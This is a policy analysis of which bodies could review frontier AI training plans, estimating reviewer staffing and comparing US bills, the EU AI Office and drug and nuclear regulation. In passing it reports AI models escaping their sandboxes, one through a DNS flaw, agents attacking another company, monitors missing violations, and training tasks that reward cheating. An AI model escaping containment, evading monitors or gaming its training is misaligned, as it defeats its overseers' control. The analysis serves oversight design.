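Capability forecasts are even harder to review. To challenge one, a reviewer needs to know how earlier models improved during training and which small experiments were misleading. Most of that knowledge comes from large training runs and is inside the companies. Khan (2026) writes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, that testing also requires access to models, frontier methods and the developers' own talent, none of which the US government currently holds. Her claim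 is a little too strong, since companies lend the institutes models and some former company researchers work in government.

The institutes have managed to hire a few senior people from frontier AI companies. Paul Christiano, who heads AI safety at CAISI, once led OpenAI's work on alignment and helped to develop the method of training models on human preferences. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, worked on governance at OpenAI. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had led research teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Because there are so few of these people, a single departure can remove much of an institute's ability to review training. Their knowledge also becomes dated, because companies change their methods every few months and former employees no longer see the results.

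NIST clearly did not design its staffing request for plan review. Nine of the 34 new posts are for research scientists and engineers, and five are for evaluation scientists. The rest include IT specialists, data scientists and administrators. The request allocates $11 million to rapid testing and $5 million to research and published evaluations. With the extra money, CAISI would aim to publish eight rather than four reports on frontier models in 2027, and twelve a year by 2029.

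### How many plans could they review?

No government has reviewed a training plan, so any estimate of the workload depends on assumptions. The one below assumes five companies, as Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. Each submits six reviewable runs a year, with one approval sometimes covering a series of similar RL runs. For a run like Alder's, one review might take 30 specialist-weeks (a specialist-week is one expert working for one week):

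- 4 weeks to read the plan, safety case and dissent report and to question their writers
- 3 weeks to examine a sample of the training tasks
- 8 weeks to attack the sandbox, for example with four people working for two weeks
- 4 weeks to stage violations and time the emergency stop
- 3 weeks to check the forecast and set the score at which training must halt
- 2 weeks to write the decision
- 6 weeks to examine checkpoints and records during the run

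The yearly workload is then 5 × 6 × 30 = 900 specialist-weeks. After holidays, training and illness, one person might work on reviews for 40 weeks a year, so the institute would need 22.5 specialists. The table changes one assumption at a time and rounds the number of staff up.

| Assumption | Reviews a year | Specialist-weeks | Specialists needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central case | 30 | 900 | 23 |
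| 3 companies | 18 | 540 | 14 |
| 10 companies | 60 | 1,800 | 45 |
| 2 runs per company | 10 | 300 | 8 |
| 20 runs per company | 100 | 3,000 | 75 |
| 10 weeks per review | 30 | 300 | 8 |
| 60 weeks per review | 30 | 1,800 | 45 |

AISI could fill 23 posts with less than a quarter of its technical staff, provided those people had the right skills. CAISI would need most or all of its employees to fill the same number. If only ten people at AISI were suitable and available, they could complete about 13 reviews a year, and four such people at CAISI could complete five.

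The number of runs is the least certain input in the table and has the largest effect on the workload. A government could therefore control the workload better by choosing a sensible trigger for review than by hiring a few extra people. But a trigger that is too narrow would solve the staffing problem only by leaving dangerous runs unreviewed.

The salaries would be affordable. At IFP's figure of $350,000 each, 23 specialists would cost about $8 million a year, and one review would cost about $260,000. If Alder's chips cost $2 an hour each, its six-week run would use about $40 million of computing, so the review would add less than 1% to that cost. Even if the government had to pay each specialist $1.5 million a year, the review would add less than 3%.

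Hiring rules may therefore matter more than the total budget, because a larger appropriation cannot help a centre that is not allowed to hire the people it needs. The House bill to put CAISI into law caps the number of "critical technical experts" the centre may hire, and the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, withdrew an amendment that would have removed the cap.

### When the deadline arrives first

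Companies would want a deadline, since a slow reviewer could leave expensive chips idle. If the law automatically approved any plan the institute had not decided on within four weeks, more than half the runs would go ahead without a completed review. With ten specialists and 30 submissions a year, AISI could fully review about 13 and would miss the deadline for the other 17.

The institute could instead spread its staff across all 30 submissions. Each submission would get about 13 specialist-weeks, less than half the time the estimate allows. Reviewers would probably cut the escape tests first, because they take the most time. Every plan would get a decision on time, but approval would offer much less reassurance.

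An institute with enough staff for the year can still run short in a busy month. Of the 30 specialist-weeks in each review, 24 come before the run starts. If all five companies submit plans at the same time, the institute has 120 specialist-weeks of urgent work. Twenty-three specialists can do 92 in four weeks, enough to finish only three reviews. A developer with a weak plan might learn to submit it when its competitors do, because the institute would be short of staff to review it.

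Under a framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026, CAISI would have to evaluate models before release, but a developer could release the model anyway if CAISI missed the deadline. Khan sees this as a weakness because the requirement binds "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". If the same rule applied to training, companies would have a reason to support the review but oppose funding for it, though OpenAI has asked Congress to fund CAISI better.

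The opposite default, making the developer wait for written consent, would keep the safeguards in place. British rules require this of laboratories doing high-risk work with modified organisms. But with ten specialists, AISI would end its first year with 17 unreviewed plans, about 15 months of work. Keeping Alder's 20,000 chips idle for four weeks would cost about $27 million, nearly three times CAISI's appropriation. Alder would presumably use the chips for other work, but it would also complain to ministers, who might order the reviewers to hurry.

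A better rule might start the review period only when the submission is complete and let the institute extend it once if it publishes its reasons. The institute would still need more staff, but a training run could no longer be approved by default because the institute was short of staff.

### How established regulators staff and fund reviews

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also judges experiments before they begin. Before the first human trial of a new drug, a company must submit its laboratory results and trial plan. The trial may start 30 days after the FDA receives them unless the agency orders a "clinical hold". This automatic approval is less risky because the FDA has teams of doctors, toxicologists, chemists and statisticians to read the submissions and can stop a trial later.

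The FDA's reviews of finished drugs show that more money can speed up reviews, but also that deadlines can distort decisions. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that let the agency hire more reviewers, and in return the agency has agreed to targets for review speed. The median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001, according to GAO. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, so the size of the effect is uncertain. An AI institute would still do well to track whether its approvals just before a deadline turn out worse than others.

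Nuclear reviewers spend far more than 30 specialist-weeks on each application. GAO reported in 2015 that certifying a reactor design cost the applicant roughly $50 million to $75 million in Nuclear Regulatory Commission fees. At the commission's rate of about $270 an hour at the time, that would buy very roughly 110 to 160 years of one person's work, though some of the money paid for contractors. A certified design may be built many times and operate for decades, which justifies some of the difference. Even so, the comparison suggests that 30 specialist-weeks would be a light review by the standards of an industry that takes catastrophic accidents seriously.

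The commission recovers nearly all its budget from the companies it regulates, except for activities that Congress excludes. If AI companies paid for plan reviews this way, the institutes' staff could grow with the number of submissions. The fee would have to be compulsory, because a company that pays voluntarily can stop when it dislikes the result. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from AISI, will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. Such gifts may help research, but they would be a poor way to fund a body that might have to tell its donors to stop.

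### What small teams have shown

A small team with the right access can find things that a large company has missed. CAISI was already tiny by a developer's standards when it found the serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and system cards (the reports companies publish with new models) credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities. In March 2026, Narayan told Parliament that AISI's testing had found "a large number" of vulnerabilities in models. The companies accepted and fixed many of these, so many of the findings were evidently real.

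Testers who attack a finished model quickly learn whether the attack works, but someone who objects to a training plan may never learn whether the objection was right. If the company changes the plan and nothing goes wrong, the objection may have prevented an accident or only wasted a month. System cards also record only what testers found, and the dangers they missed matter more to a reviewer who is about to approve a run.

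The institutes could test themselves before any law required them to review plans. A company could give them the plan for a finished run, without the results, and ask them to forecast the model's abilities and list the weaknesses in its containment. Researchers could then compare their answers with what happened and, if secrecy allowed, with the answers of engineers from another company. OpenAI's preparations before its September escape would be a particularly good test case, because anyone who had already heard about the DNS flaw could sit out while the others looked for it.

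## Which other bodies or new powers could fill the role?

No other public body currently approves training plans. The European Union's AI Office comes closest, because companies must tell it about some very large runs before the runs finish, but it cannot refuse permission. Most pending bills in the US Congress would have models examined only after training. One would let the commerce secretary suspend development in an emergency, and another would halt large runs until a new agency could review them.

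Four questions apply to each candidate: would it see the plan before the run, could it stop the run, does it have the expertise, and who is it independent of?

### The EU AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The Act presumes that such a model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it, a tenth of the threshold in the American rule proposed in 2024.

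Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The duty can therefore arise before training ends, and sometimes before it begins. According to the Act's preamble, developers allocate computing power well in advance, and in its July 2025 guidelines the Commission asks them to estimate the total before the main pretraining run starts.

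The hypothetical 500-billion-parameter model, trained on 50,000 chips, would pass 10²⁵ FLOP on the sixth day of its 52-day run. If the two-week notification period started only then, the Commission might not hear about the run until day 20. But if the company had settled its compute budget a month before the start, it would have to notify the Commission about two weeks before training began.

A notification contains much less than a training plan. The developer must show that the model meets the threshold, which may take little more than an estimate of compute, and it does not have to wait for a reply. A later reinforcement learning run might not require a new notification, because the guidelines treat further training by the same developer as part of the same model's lifecycle. Alder's run would use 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the threshold, but the Office might receive no new notification if Alder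 had already notified the Commission of the starting model.

The code of practice that accompanies the Act adds further commitments. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were among the first signatories in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Under the safety and security chapter, a signatory gives the AI Office a framework describing how it manages severe risks, including an estimate of when it will have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has now. The signatory also runs lighter tests at set points during development, such as after a certain amount of training compute, and promises to continue developing a model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

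That promise resembles a condition on training, but the company judges its own risks. The full report on a particular model is normally due only when the company puts the model on the market.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model, require the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $40 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.2 billion.

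This gives the Office considerable influence over a company that wants European customers, but no direct way to stop a run. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the market restrictions apply to making the model available. A company could therefore argue that an unfinished model is outside the Office's reach. The Office could reply that the notification duty would make little sense if the law did not cover models still in training. Until a court decides, a reviewer could not count on getting the documents in time.

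The European AI Office has more than 125 staff, but many are lawyers and policy specialists, and, like the institutes, it has difficulty hiring people who have carried out large training runs. A panel of independent scientists can send it formal alerts about dangerous models. The Office is independent of the American government and of the companies, but it is part of the European Commission department that also promotes Europe's digital industry.

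### Making CAISI permanent

Two proposals in Congress would strengthen CAISI, but neither would have it review training plans. The first, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would establish the centre in law, rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and order a study of whether to move it. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026. It would authorise up to $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, Roll Call reports, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, called the amount insufficient but withdrew his amendment to raise it to $100 million.

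The second is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) gives CAISI's share as $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. By the Institute for Progress's estimate of staff costs, $20 million would pay for about 48 people and $100 million for about 240. The larger sum could easily cover the 23 specialists that plan review would need under the central estimate, but neither proposal would require companies to submit their training plans for review.

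The draft also relies on licensed private auditors. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would each undergo an audit twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In return, the federal government would override many state laws on AI development for three years. Generally applicable laws and laws that apply after deployment would survive, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, largely because of its effect on state law.

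### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan turned the safety part of the draft into a separate bill in July. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) lists two other Republicans and two other Democrats among the original sponsors. The House referred the bill to the energy and commerce committee and the science committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

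The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest, among bills with support from both parties, to providing a power to stop a run. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

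The secretary could issue a provisional order without a completed technical assessment, and it would last up to 45 days. The developer would normally get a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. It could also ask for a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed if the secretary made a new finding. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

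If the monitors failed in the second week of Alder's six-week run and the model got into a hospital network, the secretary could halt training with a provisional order that could last longer than the rest of the run. But if an inspector found before the run that the monitors missed one violation in ten, the secretary would have to show that this created a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, which would be hard when nothing had yet escaped the sandbox. A plan reviewer needs the power to refuse a run because its safeguards are inadequate, without proving that a disaster is near.

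The bill's definitions make an order before pretraining even harder. They describe a frontier model as one a developer has trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a developer could argue that a model it has not yet started to train is not covered. An existing model about to undergo reinforcement learning fits the definition better. The bill also adds the compute from later training to the original total, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by splitting one large run into many small ones.

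Large developers would have to register before developing a frontier model. To register, a company would provide its name, addresses, owners and contacts, but no information about its next training run. The penalty for not registering would be $10,000 a day, or $420,000 over Alder's six weeks, roughly 1% of the cost of the chips.

Independent verification may be the most useful part for a plan reviewer. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed organisation to assess whether their precautions were adequate. The organisation would have access to unredacted records, systems and staff, and would report at least every six months. It could presumably ask for a training plan, but it would not have to review every run, and a six-week run could begin and end between two reports. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours.

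The requirement would apply only to companies that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A well-funded laboratory with no product could spend that much and still be exempt.

The commerce secretary would appoint a new under secretary for AI security, who would license these organisations and write the rules. The commerce secretary would have to consult the under secretary before issuing an order but could ignore the advice. The final decision would therefore rest with the head of a department that promotes AI. The bill would also make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That could have prevented restrictions like those on Mythos and Fable in June, unless officials had claimed a different reason.

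The bill would forbid states to require outside approval as a condition of training where the purpose is to prevent catastrophic risks. This would close off one route to plan review by states. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws this part targets.

*Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add language on containing models after the attack on Hugging Face. By the end of November, Trahan was rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would override only weaker state laws and would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build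 their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

Those audits could come closer to a review of training plans than anything in the July text. Recursive self-improvement happens inside a company, possibly long before the company releases anything, so an auditor would have to ask how it plans to use its current model to train the next one. The published description does not specify whether the audit must come before a run.

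### Bills that would test the finished model

The American AI Security Act would require the National Security Agency to review AI models before release. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026, and it is with the House energy and intelligence committees. A developer would give the agency the model and information about its training, safety tests and planned deployment. The agency would have 30 days to examine it and could take another 30, MeriTalk reports. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed the deadline.

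Reviewers would learn how the company had trained the model only after training had finished. They could ask for better safeguards on the product, but it would be too late to prevent an escape during training. The bill's main advantage is the reviewers' expertise in classified matters. Gottheimer argues that outside organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. His argument is convincing for weapons and cyberattacks, but less so for judging whether a training task rewards cheating.

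The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would use the Energy Department instead. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes mandatory testing for developers above a compute threshold and a plan for permanent federal oversight. Under the text at congress.wiki, these developers would have to provide detailed information about training and design, and violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The department has experts on nuclear weapons and some of the government's largest supercomputers, so it could repeat training experiments that CAISI could not afford. But the bill would require developers to take part in the tests as a condition of deploying a model, not of training one.

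### A pause until an agency exists

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, announced a more drastic bill on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began releasing Astra (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced the House version. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would then monitor frontier systems at every stage of their life cycle. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and that both bills are in committee.

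This is the only one of these bills that would block a large training run by default until the government consented, as Britain does with laboratories' riskiest work on modified organisms. But the sponsors' summary refers to "model review processes" and does not specify whether the agency would review a training plan, a checkpoint or a finished model.

The permanent ban on superintelligence could also block training runs that a reviewer might otherwise approve with conditions. The summary's definition of superintelligence includes any system that can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some people would say that current models already meet this definition, and if the agency agreed, it would have to forbid runs to train similar models.

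The new agency would have no duty to promote AI, which would remove one conflict of interest. But it would have to hire reviewers while every large training run in the country was on hold. The institutes already struggle to recruit reviewers, so a pause that Congress expected to last six months could last much longer.

### What the new Congress changes

All these bills will expire on 3 January 2027, when the newly elected Congress meets, unless they become law first. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which proposed an AI safety review office in the Commerce Department, expired in the same way. Vedomosti reports that House Republicans hope to pass the summer's AI bill before the deadline. Sponsors can reintroduce an expired bill, but it must go through the committees again.

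Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. They could pass a bill in the House by themselves, but would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators, if every member voted and every Democrat supported the bill.

Democrats also disagree on what to do. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes several other plans. Ro Khanna wants to ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist. Ted Lieu would require companies to keep a way to shut down their systems and let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophes. Senator Mark Warner proposes a testing process led by NIST.

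A law on incident reports and audits looks more likely than one requiring permission to train. Members of both parties already support audits, and OpenAI has asked for mandatory national rules. The change in Congress improves the chances that such a law will cover recursive self-improvement, since Trahan may now advance her version without Obernolte. Her version would still have to get past the president, whose June order on frontier models ruled out licensing under its own provisions.

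### Evaluators inside the companies

Without waiting for Congress, a company could give outside evaluators the "employee-like access" that Anthropic's chief executive has called for. That might mean a desk in the office, an account on the internal message system and the right to attend the meeting where staff approve a run. The evaluator could then read a plan while it was still a draft, and might hear an engineer's doubts that were left out of the final document.

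The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants for decades. The commission employs them and limits how long they may stay at one site, partly to keep them from becoming too close to the people they inspect. It can also shut a plant down. By contrast, an evaluator working at an AI company's invitation could lose access after an unwelcome report.

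To make the arrangement useful for plan review, the company would have to agree in advance to let the evaluator say publicly that it had objected, and not to remove the evaluator without a public explanation. The company could also promise to wait a fixed number of days after any objection. These commitments would be weaker than a legal power to stop the run, but they would give the evaluator more influence than a right to read documents.

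### Private auditors and research centres

Private auditors could provide more reviewers than a government could quickly hire, and could pay them salaries closer to the industry's. But the developer usually chooses and pays its auditors.

There is good evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid affects what they report. In 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues reported on a two-year experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers had some factories audited by people who were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund, and knew that others might check their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

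An AI law could copy this by charging developers a compulsory fee and letting a public body assign the auditors. The FRONTIER Act requires conflict-of-interest rules and proof of independence from the industry, but lets each developer hire its own verifier. It also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models they assess. Few organisations might accept the work without that protection, but it also leaves a careless verifier with less to lose, mainly its licence.

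OpenAI supports independent assessment. Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, backed two Californian bills in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), one on designating qualified assessors and the other on standards for AI auditors. Lehane would prefer federal rules, since they could set the same standards nationwide for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information.

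The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centres to assess the classified cyber tests. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, are nonprofit laboratories that work mainly for a government sponsor. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they avoid taking money from developers. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, though the federation accepts that adding an assessor takes time.

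These centres would suit the containment half of a plan review too. Their staff could inspect a network and try to break out of a sandbox. Fewer of them will have trained a frontier model, so forecasting capabilities would be as hard for them as for anyone else. The centres would also depend on Defense Department money, which might make it awkward for them to criticise a run the department wanted.

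### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump's Super Intelligence Force has political authority that CAISI lacks, because its head, the director of national intelligence, can take a warning directly to the president. The force has told companies to report incidents but has not announced a requirement that they submit training plans. A White House instruction alone does not give it legal power to halt a run.

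The force could still ask for a plan, and a company that remembered June might think it unwise to refuse. Intelligence agencies could tell the force who is trying to steal the model, which most reviewers don't know. But the force depends almost entirely on the president. A company would not know whether an objection was due to a weak sandbox or a political quarrel, and the public might never hear about the objection.

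### Approval on the model of drug regulation

Many proposals for licensing AI borrow from the US Food and Drug Administration. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines how far the comparison works. It defines approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests before a later step and uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed.

Testing and the power to refuse strengthen each other. A firm tests more thoroughly when it needs the regulator's consent, and the regulator can insist on certain methods because it will not approve a product without them. Drug companies also submit new products every few years, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator. AI developers could have the same reason, since they would submit a new training plan every few months.

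Carpenter and Ezell think frontier AI may not meet the conditions under which the system works for drugs. Researchers can combine results from thousands of patients because they all take the same molecule, whereas a model changes whenever someone trains it further or connects it to new tools. Doctors also know many of the ways a drug can cause harm and can measure how often it damages the liver, but nobody can list all the ways a new model might cause harm, let alone give each a probability. Finally, a regulator must be able to tell when development is taking place, which is easier for a clinical trial in a hospital than for a training run on a company's own computers.

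They leave open the possibility of approval. Large runs need so much computing power that data centre operators might notice an unreported one, and a small number of very large developers would be easier to supervise. Few companies train at the frontier, and several real escapes since 2024 have given reviewers specific failures to look for.

One difference between drugs and AI favours reviewing AI earlier. A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused and harms no one. Someone can steal an unreleased AI model and use it, and the model itself can attack another company, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval should also apply to a large training run, to some later changes, or to the data centre that houses the model.

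Drug regulation also suggests that developers might not meet conditions attached to a run's approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further research. A drug may stay on the market for decades, so a regulator can still ask for the missing study, but a six-week training run would be long over by then. A reviewer of training runs would therefore need conditions that take effect automatically, such as a halt when a checkpoint exceeds a set score.

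### Objections to approval before training

Review delays could make training less safe as well as leave chips idle. If every new method needs a new review, a company may keep extending an approved run when it should start again with a safer design. Reviewers may also prefer methods they already understand. Approving a range of similar runs together would reduce the delays, but the first company to try something unfamiliar would still wait longest.

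The delay from a review looks less serious when compared with pauses companies have already chosen, such as OpenAI's 11 days in September and Anthropic's six weeks or more from November. A four-week review that prevented one such pause might save time. But a company chooses when to pause, and a backlogged reviewer could make it wait at the worst time.

Each additional reviewer makes a leak more likely. If a company had to send the same plan to the AI Office, an American agency and a private verifier, a thief would need to break into only the least secure of the three. One reviewer could instead examine the plan at the company and send its conclusions to the others, but the others would have to trust its work.

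Approval could also entrench large firms. A review at the $260,000 estimated earlier would add 13% to the computing cost of a $2 million run, but less than 1% to that of Alder's. Lehane warns against rules that protect incumbents and wants safety requirements to apply only to the few well-resourced laboratories at the frontier. A high threshold would spare most small companies the expense, but established developers would still have an advantage because they will help write the standards and will know what reviewers expect. It would also be a mistake to exempt a dangerous run because the company behind it is small.

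The last objection is that developers would move their training abroad, since renting chips in another country is much easier than moving a factory. This is a serious problem for Britain, where few of the largest developers train. It is less serious for the European Union, whose rules apply to any developer that sells there, and for the United States, which could write a law that binds American companies wherever they train. Neither the EU nor the US could control a Chinese developer that doesn't sell in either market. A brief review would reduce American companies' lead over Chinese ones only slightly, but a pause of several years could eliminate it.

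The following table compares the candidates. For the bills, it assumes that Congress passes them as their sponsors introduced or described them.

| Candidate | Sees the plan before the run? | Can stop the run? | Expertise | Independent of whom? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Sometimes a compute estimate | No, but it can restrict sales in the EU | Law and model testing; little experience of large runs | Companies and the US government, but in a department that promotes digital industry |
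| CAISI in law, with $20m or $100m a year | Only if the company agrees | No | Model testing; more staff with $100m | Companies, but not the Commerce Department |
| Commerce secretary under the FRONTIER Act | No | Yes, for an imminent catastrophe | New under secretary and licensed verifiers | Companies, but not the president |
| NSA under the American AI Security Act | No | No, but it can delay release | Cyber and classified work | Companies, but not the president |
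| Energy Department under S. 2938 | No | No, but deployment depends on taking part in tests | Weapons science and supercomputing | Companies, but not the president |
| New agency under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Possibly | Yes | None until it hires | Companies and promotional departments |
| Evaluators inside companies | Yes, if the company agrees | No | Potentially high | Government, but they need the company's permission |
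| Private auditors | If they ask and the contract or law allows it | No | Varies | Government, but usually not the client |
| Federally funded research centres | Only if the company agrees | No | Good on security; less on frontier training | Companies, but not their government sponsors |
| Super Intelligence Force | No known duty to submit one | No known legal power | Intelligence and security | Companies, but not the president |
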